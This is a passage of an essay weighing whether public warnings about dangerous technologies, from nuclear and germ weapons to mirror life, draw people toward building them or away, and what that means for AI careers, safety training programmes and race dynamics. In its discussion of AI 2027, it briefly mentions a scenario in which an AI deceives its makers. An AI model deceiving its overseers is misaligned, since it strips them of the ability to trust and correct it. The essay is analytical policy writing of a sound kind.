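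Flerov's letter may not have changed much. Peierls thought it unclear whether it would have made a difference by itself. A Soviet spy had sent Moscow the British report in October 1941, six months before Flerov wrote. Officials did nothing with it at first, because the Germans were approaching Moscow and because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. After further intelligence about German work, Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg also credit the spies' reports for the Kremlin's interest. Even a popular Russian tribute to Flerov, on Scientific Russia, says he came back from the front in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed the Western project.

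Igor Golovin, who worked for the head of the Soviet project, said the lack of any American response to one of Flerov's discoveries helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes the remark from a book by the American weapons scientist Herbert York. Still, the secrecy probably did more good than harm, because it mostly confirmed what Soviet spies had already reported and it kept the Germans from learning a number they badly needed.

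Neither the spies nor the silence produced a large Soviet programme, and far more people were brought in after the bomb was shown to work than after any warning. In May 1945 the programme's leaders were asking for only 400 more people at the main laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority, and official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people involved, most in mining, prospecting and construction.

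### The experts who said no

In 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, the American government considered whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, which would be far more powerful than an atomic bomb. Its scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, opposed it. Holloway explains in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) that supporters of the bomb won by arguing that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. President Truman approved its development in January 1950.

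The Americans knew nothing about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme until its first test in 1953. The programme had begun because of intelligence about American work, and Truman's decision made it more urgent. Oppenheimer's committee had as much authority as any group of scientists could have, but fear of what the Soviets might be building outweighed its advice.

Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, had earlier turned down invitations to join the atomic project. He wrote in 1988 that he and his colleagues had believed their work was "absolutely necessary as a means of achieving a balance in the world". He had accepted that the weapon was terrible and concluded that his side had to have it, much as some people accept that AI is dangerous and conclude that they should build it carefully.

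### Two stories about germ weapons

The best-documented case of a warning attracting somebody to a weapon is al-Qaeda's interest in chemical and biological weapons. On 15 April 1999, its deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote to its military commander that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done so by repeatedly worrying in public that such weapons were easy to make. President Clinton, among others, had been giving speeches about this threat for years.

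After the Taliban fell, The Wall Street Journal obtained the computer containing the message. 911plus, a website about the September 11 attacks, reproduces the passage from a book by the journalist Peter Bergen. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qaida's Anthrax Program*, Zawahiri and the commander started a weapons programme the next month, after studying Western books on the subject.

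This is very close to what Bostrom means by an attention hazard, but Zawahiri can't have been entirely right about al-Qaeda's ignorance. Long War Journal (2005) reports that a weapons maker known as Abu Khabab had been working independently before the message. Harmouch (2026) describes al-Qaeda's ambition to get such weapons as longstanding and notes that Osama bin Laden called it a religious duty. Zawahiri was also trying to persuade a colleague that they had been too slow, and pointing to the enemy's fear helped his case. American warnings probably raised the priority of biological weapons for people who already wanted something like them. They did not raise it much, since the programme's budget was between $2,000 and $4,000, and al-Qaeda never carried out a biological attack.

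The evidence about Shiro Ishii is much weaker. Ishii, a Japanese army doctor, led Unit 731, which developed biological weapons and experimented on prisoners. According to the usual story, he got the idea from the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against chemical and biological warfare, reasoning that if the whole world wanted to outlaw such weapons, they must be worth having. Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program* presents this as fact, but more careful accounts treat it as hearsay.

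The story is plausible, because people sometimes infer that a forbidden thing must be powerful. But Ishii had other reasons to pursue biological weapons. He argued that bacteria would be cheaper than conventional weapons, and from 1928 he travelled abroad collecting research on germ warfare. Seeing foreign scientists' work would surely have impressed him more than reading a treaty.

The Protocol was also an unusually weak ban. It outlawed the use of these weapons but did not stop countries from acquiring and storing them (Zanders, 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). A government could therefore obey the treaty and still prepare for an enemy who might break it. Zanders credits the Protocol with laying the foundations for later efforts to eliminate both kinds of weapon completely. Even if the Protocol did inspire Ishii, that would have to be weighed against every programme those efforts ended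 or prevented.

### A pause and a taboo

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to put genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a dangerous engineered germ might escape from a laboratory. They paused some of the work and in 1975 met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to agree on rules. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which pays for much of America's medical research, issued guidelines that classified experiments by risk.

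The historian Luis Campos calls the Asilomar meeting, often held up as a model of scientists governing themselves, "incredibly messy and human" (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and according to Campos the participants didn't start writing guidelines until lawyers mentioned liability.

The biologists at Asilomar also gave up very little. They delayed some experiments and then did them more safely. Investors still backed Genentech, one of the first companies based on recombinant DNA, when it opened in 1976. Asilomar shows that a warning can change how scientists work on a valuable technology, but not that it can make them abandon it.

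Human reproductive cloning is a stricter test, because the norm forbids it altogether. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. That November UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for science and culture, declared that countries should not permit the reproductive cloning of people, and many have since outlawed it. The uproar did attract a few people. The American physicist Richard Seed announced that he would clone humans, and a company linked to a UFO religion claimed in 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby, but never offered proof. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has credibly reported a cloned child. But the taboo has been easy to keep, because cloning animals often produces sick or dead offspring and most people who want children have better ways to have them.

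### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, but life overwhelmingly uses just one of the two. Mirror life would be made entirely of the reversed forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, so if one escaped, it could spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. Mirror life does not exist yet, but scientists might be able to make it in 10 to 30 years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026).

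Chemists pointed out the danger of mirror bacteria in 1992, but for almost three decades the warning made little difference. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were one of their favourites. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells, told Ornes. They liked the difficulty, the possible new drugs and what the work might reveal about the origin of life. None of them was an immunologist. According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), the foundation awarded $4 million to a group that hoped to build mirror cells. Chinese and European funders supported related work.

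The same year, Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biological risks, including mirror life. In 2022 he described his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the experts he asked could find one. By early 2024 a larger group was trying to disprove the idea that mirror cells would threaten humanity. It included Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant. Glass heard the arguments that year and "started feeling ill". He realised that much of his work over two decades might be helping to make a catastrophe possible.

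In December 2024, 38 scientists in nine countries, by the J. Craig Venter Institute's count, published a warning about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*. The accompanying *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* concedes that publication "inevitably draws attention to a potentially destructive scientific development", but gives two reasons for publishing anyway. First, without a warning, well-meaning scientists would probably create mirror bacteria sooner or later, and might make them hardier to help them grow in the laboratory. Second, creating them within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, so a malicious reader could do little with the information, while scientists and funders could use the time to keep the obstacles in place.

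That reasoning seems sound for mirror life, but only the first reason carries over to AI, where well-meaning people are also on course to build something dangerous. The second reason doesn't apply because anyone a warning encourages to build AI can find an industry that already has the money, chips and engineers.

The warning's main effect so far has been restraint. Ireland reports that the warning's authors do not believe anyone is still trying to make mirror bacteria. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders have said they will not fund such work. Britain's main public research funder has gone less far, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. According to *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), a newsletter from biosecurity groups, an American non-profit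 and a Chinese arms control association jointly declared that nobody should ever create such organisms, and the British government promised to work on the risks.

These are mostly recommendations and promises, which a determined laboratory could ignore. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium at once. Researchers also disagree about where to stop. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, could produce useful drugs but would also bring mirror life closer. The WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists regard building one as a red line. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China, thinks a mirror ribosome is worth developing and says living mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science.

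A few scientists doubt the danger. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist in Texas, told Ornes that mirror organisms were "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. He had earlier argued in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that they would compete poorly with ordinary bacteria. But doubting the danger doesn't mean wanting to build mirror organisms, and hardly anyone now says they want to.

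Mirror life is the strongest example here of a warning that deterred builders, because people with grants and plans changed their minds after hearing it. But the warning has had only two years to attract anyone, and a secret project might not be known yet. The scientists who stopped could also keep their careers, since they can still make ordinary synthetic cells. Glass himself thinks the temptation may return. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, he imagines a drug company promising to build mirror life safely and asking everyone to trust it.

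### Projects that nobody began

Weapons projects that a warning prevented leave almost no records, just like AI companies that nobody founded, so the famous cases probably make warnings seem to attract more people than they do. Reporters published Zawahiri's message because al-Qaeda went on to start a weapons programme. If another militant read the same books and decided that germs were too dangerous to handle, newspapers would not report it.

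We know about the biologists who gave up on mirror life only because they had already started working on it. If Adamala had learned of the danger in 2018, she might have applied for a different grant and left no record of having been deterred. Sakharov's refusals are on record because of what he did later, while other Soviet physicists who avoided bomb work are mostly forgotten. Secret weapons programmes are also easy to miss, but a large one employs thousands of people and is usually discovered eventually.

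### Where AI falls

Four differences between these cases seem important.

| Technology | Rival to fear | Size of the prize | Did experts agree to stop? | Did funders hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Nazi Germany | Victory in a world war | No, they agreed only on secrecy | No |
| Hydrogen bomb | Soviet Union | Military advantage | Oppenheimer's committee opposed it, others disagreed | No |
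| Recombinant DNA | None of importance | New medicines and a new industry | Yes, for a while | They set safety rules |
| Human cloning | None | Small | Mostly | Mostly |
| Mirror life | None so far | Some new drugs | Mostly | Many did |
| Frontier AI | Other companies and countries | Enormous | No | No |

Of these technologies, nuclear bombs are the most similar to AI because fear of a rival can motivate people to build either one. OpenAI's founders feared Google much as Szilard feared Germany, and America and China each have reason to fear what the other might do with superintelligence. By contrast, nobody gains much by being first to make a mirror bacterium. Think Global Health points out that even as a weapon it would harm people indiscriminately, though an extremist group might want that.

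AI companies can also earn money from each new model long before AI threatens humanity, whereas a mirror bacterium that doesn't work is nearly worthless. And biologists can describe what they want to prevent. The UK government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert meeting in January 2025, stresses the difference between individual mirror molecules and anything able to reproduce itself. No such difference separates a useful AI model from a dangerous one, so AI companies would find it harder to agree on a stopping point even if they wanted one.

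AI researchers don't agree that they should stop, and few of them see extinction as the main worry. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and kept building it. Even if researchers agreed to stop, that might not be enough to halt the work while each side fears a rival, as Oppenheimer's committee found.

Funding may be the largest difference between frontier AI and mirror life. Mirror life research depended on a few public agencies and foundations, so a handful of refusals could end most of it. Frontier AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so even a refusal by every charitable foundation would barely affect them.

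Six cases can't show which of these differences matters most, especially since the differences tend to occur together. Governments that fear a rival usually also fund the work, and experts find it easier to renounce a technology when the potential benefit is small. The cases do suggest that the same kind of warning can lead people to build in one field and hold back in another, depending on what they stand to gain or lose by stopping.

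Szilard nearly secured an agreement not to publish, even though there was a rival to worry about. In April 1939 he needed only one more laboratory, but Joliot refused because he expected others to publish anyway and feared losing his funding if he fell behind. The companies at the frontier of AI are also few, and one that considers slowing down by itself has the same two worries as Joliot.

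## Do warned people join AI companies, work on safety or stay away?

Nobody has followed a random group of people who heard a warning about AI risk to see which jobs they took. The closest evidence comes from programmes that train people already worried about AI to do safety work, some of which keep track of their graduates.

### Where safety trainees end up

MATS, the largest of these programmes, pairs aspiring safety researchers with mentors for about three months. By its own count, it has trained 446 people in four years, and about 80% of them now work in AI safety or security.

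In 2024 MATS surveyed graduates of its first four rounds, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control (giving AI systems the right goals, or preventing them from doing damage if that fails). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one person, or 1.4%, reported working on capabilities.

The capabilities figure is less reliable than it looks. MATS first published it as 7%, then removed two people who had not finished the programme during the study period and two who had replied late. Counting the late replies would make it 4.1%, or three graduates. Two of them described jobs involving pretraining at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text, so these jobs are about as central to capabilities as any could be. The third was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety,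 which hardly sounds like capabilities work.

The roughly 85 graduates who didn't reply matter more than these corrections, because someone who has gone to build AI may not want to tell a safety programme about it. If one in five of those who didn't reply did capabilities work, the true share of graduates doing it would be about 11%.

LinkedIn profiles avoid this problem. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked at the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS. He found that roughly 80% were still working in AI safety, and later estimated that 4.5%, or about 30 people, worked at frontier companies but not on their safety teams. Some of them may do policy or security work. Clay judged by eye what counted as safety, with some help from AI tools, and he could only find people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn.

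So the share of trainees who go on to build AI is probably between 1% and 11%. That's low, but these people are unusually committed to safety, probably much more so than a student who has just watched an alarming video about AI. MATS advertises mainly among people already interested in AI safety, asks applicants difficult questions about it, and pays much less than an industry internship. In the 2024 survey, 30% of graduates said they would have taken part for no pay. People like that are unlikely to leave safety work for a higher salary, and many would presumably have gone into it without MATS.

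Far more people also want to work on AI safety than there are places for them. According to an analysis of its admissions, MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 round and made about 120 offers. The roughly 2,000 people without offers had taken the danger seriously enough to apply, and many presumably have useful technical skills. Some will have found other safety jobs. One MATS graduate told the programme that they had applied for safety positions for years and were starting to doubt it was worthwhile, and people who never got in must find it harder still. Frontier companies have many more vacancies than safety organisations do. If warnings lead many people into capabilities work by way of safety, it probably happens mostly among these unsuccessful applicants, and MATS's surveys don't cover them.

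MATS, an AI safety training program, scores many of its applicants, so it could compare the later careers of the last people it accepted and the first it turned away, who should be about equally able and equally worried about AI. Most of their later jobs are public. If many of those who just missed a place were building AI two years later, that would suggest that warnings lead people to join AI companies when there are too few safety jobs.

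### Students who changed course

In 2023 Coefficient Giving, a funder then called Open Philanthropy, surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, some of them employees of AI companies. It asked them to list the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any. One of its grantmakers reports the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*.

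| Influence | Share who listed it |
|---|---|
| A university group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| Writing by Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice*, a book on extinction risks | 4% |

At most 61 of the 329 people mentioned Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Ord. But the table probably understates the influence of warnings, because people in university groups pass them on. It probably also overstates the influence of the programmes, because Coefficient Giving, which ran the survey, funds many of them and found some of its respondents through them.

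The same grantmaker collected nine people's accounts of how they came to this work. Someone handed Marius Hobbhahn *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He went on to a master's and a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work, and in 2023 he founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Gabriel Wu received *The Precipice* when he arrived at Harvard, joined a small group that discussed extinction over dinner, and now does alignment research at OpenAI. Ryan Kidd was doing a doctorate in physics when *The Precipice* convinced him that AI was the most pressing danger, and he now co-directs MATS.

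These stories are good evidence that a warning can lead a talented person into safety work. Hobbhahn seems an especially clear case, since he read the book before he had chosen a career and spent years acting on it. The stories are poor evidence that warnings deter people from building AI, because none of the nine mentions giving up a plan to do so. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, was expecting to go into finance, so his move into safety did not reduce the number of people building AI.

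The grantmaker chose these people because she admired their work, so they would not include anyone who read *The Precipice* at Harvard and then joined a team that trains larger models. Her appendix on how such programmes might do harm lists misrepresenting ideas, alienating potential allies and giving power to the wrong people, but not supplying AI companies with staff, which is a strange omission for a team that gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

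### Should a worried person work at an AI company?

Nanda worked at Anthropic before moving to DeepMind, and Wu is at OpenAI. Both do safety research, so they would count as successes in the surveys, but people who share their worries disagree about whether they should.

The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours used to advertise jobs at OpenAI that were only loosely related to safety. In 2024, having lost confidence in the company, it cut its listings to jobs directly in safety or security. Some readers wanted it to drop OpenAI altogether, but it replied that advertising a job does not mean endorsing the employer. That position is reasonable if safety staff make the company's products safer without bringing them out sooner.

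Kidd doubts that anyone can separate safety work from capabilities work. "All safety work is capabilities work," he said in January 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He compared AI to an aeroplane. Capabilities researchers improve the engine and safety researchers improve the steering, but once people can steer the plane, they have a reason to pay for a bigger engine. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped make ChatGPT popular. Kidd says he is "50-50" on whether inventing it sped AI up unnecessarily.

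He defends the method by saying that somebody else would soon have invented it. He also thinks that delaying ChatGPT by a year or two would have allowed very little extra safety research, because the field was tiny until ChatGPT drew people into it. He may be right about research, but he leaves out everyone else who could have used the time, including governments. If ChatGPT helped the safety field grow more than years of argument had, it surely helped the companies grow even more.

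*Quotes*, a collection of remarks on how safety efforts can backfire, includes an argument by Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk. He divides safety problems into legible ones, which company leaders and governments can see and understand, and illegible ones, which they can't. Leaders are unlikely to release a system while they can see a problem with it. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones, which won't delay it. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may do no good or even do harm, much like capabilities work.

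Dai's argument depends on companies holding back flawed systems, as Google did with its chatbots and OpenAI did not. If a company will release a system whatever its safety staff do, fixing a flaw improves the system without hastening its release. So the argument is strongest for cautious companies, the kind that worried people prefer to join.

A safety researcher can partly avoid helping to make AI more powerful by choosing work that a company has little commercial reason to fund, as Nielsen recommended. Testing whether a model would help someone make a weapon seems less likely to speed up a product than teaching it to follow instructions. But the career surveys count both as safety work if the job has that name, so some of the people they count may be doing more to make AI powerful than to make it safe.

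### People who left and people who stayed

Some people who helped build AI have stopped. Geoffrey Hinton, who once told Bostrom that the prospect of discovery was too sweet, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was 75 and had already made his discoveries, so he gave up less of his career than Jeffrey Ladish did. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, Ladish was a security engineer at Anthropic until 2022, when he quit to study how AI can escape human control. He now spends much of his time warning the public. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, became a critic of its safety practices, and later co-wrote *AI 2027*.

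Others have resigned without leaving the industry. Jan Leike led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence until 2024, when he left in protest at how the company treated safety. He joined Anthropic the same month. His resignation embarrassed OpenAI, but he continued to work at a frontier AI company, as did the researchers who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

Public resignations are a bad measure of how many people warnings deter. They involve a few well-known people, most of whom had already worked at the companies for years. Somebody who turns down a recruiter because of a book about extinction has no reason to announce it. Those who resigned also tend to have learned about the danger on the job, so public warnings may have had little to do with their decision to leave.

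Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some of them think the problem is fixable, and others say that training should stop. They all still worked at the companies, though they could easily find other jobs, so even believing that training should stop doesn't always make a person leave.

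Worried employees may stay because they hope to fix the problem, own a lot of company stock, or think a replacement would care less. The last reason applies the case for careful builders to a single employee, and it might be correct. OpenAI responded to the report by saying that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back. If every worried employee had quit in 2023, nobody inside the companies would be pressing for either. But nobody knows whether the companies will do what they say, and in the meantime most of these employees are presumably helping to build the next model.

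### Would moral stigma slow AI down?

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks many more people would leave the field if the public saw building AI as evil rather than just risky. He argued in 2023 that a moral backlash could make AGI much less likely to arrive by 2043. In his scenario, something outrageous, such as mass unemployment or murders committed with AI, leads people to direct the fears they already have from films at real companies. They then treat AI researchers as morally tainted. Friends and relatives shun the researchers, most of whom quit because they can earn a good living in cybersecurity or computer games without being despised.

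Miller expects the stigma to spread from researchers to anyone who deals with them. Investors who avoid tobacco and weapons would avoid AI too, and so would banks, landlords and chip suppliers. Governments would find it easier to agree on and enforce a ban, because ordinary people would report violators. His precedents include chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s.

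He is probably right that AI researchers are vulnerable to disapproval, since they are used to being admired. He was also right that hostility would grow. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a recent surge of discontent with AI companies on both the left and the right. But so far this discontent hasn't made the work shameful, and cloning is a weak precedent because hardly anyone stood to make money from cloned babies.

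Money is also the main difficulty for his claim about talent, because an employer can offer higher pay if disapproval puts people off a job. In *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020), the economists Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber used surveys, labour-market data and a laboratory experiment to show that work people regard as immoral pays better, and that the people who mind acting immorally the least are the most likely to do it. A frontier AI company spends far more on computers than on salaries, so it could raise pay considerably without adding much to its total costs.

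The second finding is more worrying for AI. Suppose a company employs 1,000 people, 400 of them cautious about AI, and stigma drives out half of the cautious employees and a tenth of the others. That leaves 200 cautious people and 540 others, so the cautious share falls from 40% to 27%. If the company then fills the 260 vacancies with people who don't mind the stigma, it has as many people building AI as before, but only 20% of them are cautious.

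Miller's own essay has an example of this in researchers who work in controversial fields, such as the study of intelligence and sex differences. He says they have put up with moral disapproval for decades, and that those who remained are disagreeable, brave and thick-skinned. He contrasts them with AI researchers, but AI researchers might become like them. A stigmatised AI company would attract people who don't care what others think. It would also keep those who are certain that they are the careful builders and that the public has misunderstood them, and both groups would be hard to warn.

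How much this matters depends on what cautious employees achieve. If they have no influence on what a company releases, the company loses only their labour when they go, and the stigma does some good by making it smaller or more expensive to run. If they are the main reason that companies test their models carefully, driving them out could be worse than leaving things as they are. The Axios report gives some support to the second view. But Anthropic's founders were among the most safety-minded people at OpenAI, and left because they didn't think they could achieve enough there.

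Stigma seems more promising when it affects money and law. A ban applies even to people who don't mind disapproval, and a company that can't buy chips can't make up for it with brave employees. But stigma would probably affect individual engineers first, because relatives can disapprove before a legislature acts. For several years, it might make the workforce less cautious without making the work any harder.

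Moral criticism could also lead to violence, which Miller opposes. In 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a blog in the suspect's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and that OpenAI's head of global affairs blamed "doomers" for inflaming people. One attack doesn't show what a whole movement is like, but it gives companies an excuse to treat all moral criticism as dangerous.

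### Counting builders gained and lost

A little algebra can show how recruitment, deterrence and safety work combine. Suppose a warning reaches *N* skilled people. A share *a* become builders because of it, and a share *b* who would have become builders don't. A share *c* enter safety work, and a fraction *m* of those later move to capabilities work. The net change in the number of builders is then

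N(a − b + cm).

Someone who would have been a builder but does safety work instead counts in both *b* and *c*. If that person later returns to capabilities work, the two entries correctly cancel out.

If *a* and *b* are both 1%, *c* is 2% and *m* is 25%, then among 10,000 people the warning leads 100 to build AI and deters 100 from doing so. It also leads 200 people into safety work, 50 of whom later leave to build AI. The net result is 50 more builders and 150 people who remain in safety work. If the warning deters 2% instead of 1%, there are 50 fewer builders than there would be without it.

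| Recruited (*a*) | Deterred (*b*) | Enter safety (*c*) | Later switch (*m*) | Change in builders | Remain in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 25% | +50 | 150 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 25% | 0 | 150 |
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 25% | −50 | 150 |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | +10 | 190 |

These inputs are illustrative. The career surveys provide evidence only about *m*. They suggest that 25% is too high for people who get into a good training programme, but may be about right for people who want to do safety work and can't find a job in it. Nobody has measured *a* or *b*, and when *m* is small, these two almost entirely determine whether a warning increases the number of builders.

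A warning can do more good than harm even if it adds builders. In 2023 MATS estimated that one more typical scholar working on safety would make up for 5 to 10 more typical capabilities researchers. One of its reasons was that most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation". At that rate, the 150 people who remain in safety in the first example would make up for 750 to 1,500 extra builders, far more than the 50 the warning adds.

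But comparing the builders with typical researchers understates how much they speed up AI. Some graduates went into pretraining at Anthropic rather than image generation, and a warning about superintelligence seems likely to recruit people who want to work on the most powerful systems. If each of the 50 builders sped up AI as much as 15 to 30 typical capabilities researchers, the advantage would disappear. A smaller multiple would be enough if Dai is right that much safety work also speeds up releases.

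The count also gives every builder equal weight, but a founder can create a company that employs thousands. If each recruited builder has a one in 1,000 chance of founding a company that speeds up AI as much as 1,000 ordinary builders would, then founders add, on average, about as much as all the other recruits combined. Yet there is about a 90% chance that none of the 100 people recruited in the example is a founder, so anyone who studied a single group would probably miss the effect.

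One such founder would reverse the result in either example. Recruiting one would change the warning's effect from 50 fewer builders to the equivalent of about 950 more, and deterring one would change it from 50 more to the equivalent of about 950 fewer.

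## Which warnings are most likely to attract builders, and would silence be safer?

Some warnings about AI present superintelligence as a prize for whoever builds it first, while others describe it as something that would kill everyone, including its builders. Nobody has tested which kind makes people want to build AI, so any prediction has to be inferred from the wording.

### What does the winner get?

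Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, asked whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. He thought this was likely if AI went quickly from human level to far beyond it. In one of his examples, a project needs nine months to reach the point where its AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. When the leader reached superintelligence, a rival six months behind would still be three months away from having an AI that did most of the work of improving itself. Bostrom added that the last breakthrough might come from a small group or even one person. A gifted programmer who read this in 2014 could have concluded that a small team with a short lead might come to dominate the world.

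Bostrom didn't mean to encourage anyone to build superintelligence. He wrote in the book's preface that controlling it looked quite difficult and that people would probably get only one chance. Near the end, in a passage that Calum Chace's *Book review* quotes, he compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb and said the sensible thing would be to put it down gently and leave the room. Readers could take the book as encouragement or as a warning. In the acknowledgements, he thanks Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Elon Musk for discussions, so three of the people the book might seem to have recruited knew some of its arguments before it came out.

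The prize for building AI first also depends on a disputed forecast that progress will be very fast. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a session of Katja Grace's online reading group on *Superintelligence*, Paul Christiano agreed that very fast progress could give one project a decisive lead, but he saw little reason to think AI exceptional without it. Someone who expects slower progress can therefore warn about AI without suggesting that whoever builds it first will control the world.

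Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, described the prize superintelligence could offer a country in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's 20 to 30 year lead in technology during the Gulf War, when it lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. He concluded that "the United States must win".

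Aschenbrenner was also worried about losing control of AI, and saw this as another reason to hurry. He argued that a country could stop for six months to make its systems safe if it were two years ahead of China, but not if it were only two months ahead. This is the argument for careful builders applied to a whole country. It would probably appeal to patriotic engineers, and perhaps to investors. Aschenbrenner (2024) mentions that he had recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

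The other side can also learn from a warning like this what it stands to lose. Aschenbrenner wrote that China would make extraordinary efforts once it took AGI seriously. He expected rapid progress and soaring revenue to bring this about. These surely matter more than an essay, but his essay probably contributed.

In 2011 Bostrom had argued against this kind of haste. A country that is already far ahead in weapons may gain little by going faster, because its discoveries leak and both sides then develop more destructive weapons. It may do better to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. Aschenbrenner agreed that American AI companies were easy to steal from, but he wanted them to tighten their security and keep going.

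*AI 2027* (2025) says that its scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation". A footnote, which *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* reproduces, denies trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and expresses hope that the events described will not happen. But readers may draw a different lesson from the story, in which the White House believes that it must keep building or "catastrophically lose to China", and the Americans turn away Chinese diplomats who propose an arms control treaty. When evidence appears that the leading company's AI is deceiving its makers, the people deciding whether to slow down stand to lose a lot of power if they do.

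In the AI 2027 scenario, a few dozen people end up with most of the power even if humans keep control of the AI. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's writers, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that these people are either technology oligarchs or members of the American executive branch, and he calls the result "technofeudalism". Most readers would find this alarming, but some might want to be among the few dozen.

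The dates in the scenario could matter as much as the prize. Warnings with very short timelines may attract people who can already build AI while putting off those who would have to learn. By mid-2027 in the scenario, most people at the leading company can no longer contribute anything useful, and the best researchers know that these are the last months in which their work will count. An experienced engineer who believed this would have a reason to join at once, but a school pupil would have almost no reason to start a degree in machine learning.

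JD Vance, the American vice president, is the best-known reader of *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Shortly after he read it, an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Nate Soares writes in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that some of his friends thought the exchange showed Vance was intent on a suicidal race, but that he was encouraged because Vance was no longer treating AI as an ordinary industry.

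Both could be right, but the exchange is weak evidence that the scenario made Vance think of AI as a race, because politicians were making the same argument for ordinary commercial reasons. Soares also quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put America behind China in the race to lead AI innovation.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that there is any prize for winning. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of an online supplement to their 2025 book, Soares writes of the AI companies, "If they get there, everyone dies." In their view, it would make no difference whether the winner was American or Chinese, careful or careless. Someone who fully believed this would have no reason to want to win.

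### When the size of the danger stops mattering

A rough calculation shows how much depends on whether the winner could control superintelligence. Suppose a government is deciding whether to build it. If the government abstains, a rival builds it with probability *p*. Whoever builds it keeps control with probability *q*, and otherwise there is a catastrophe. Let winning be worth *W*, a rival's victory *L*, and a catastrophe −*D*, compared with a world in which nobody builds it. Then building is worth

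qW − (1 − q)D

and abstaining is worth

p[qL − (1 − q)D].

Suppose that winning is worth 10, that a rival's victory is worth −10, and that a catastrophe is ten times as bad, at −100.

| Chance that the winner keeps control | Building looks better if the chance that a rival builds it is above |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 10% | 98% |
| 0% | Never |

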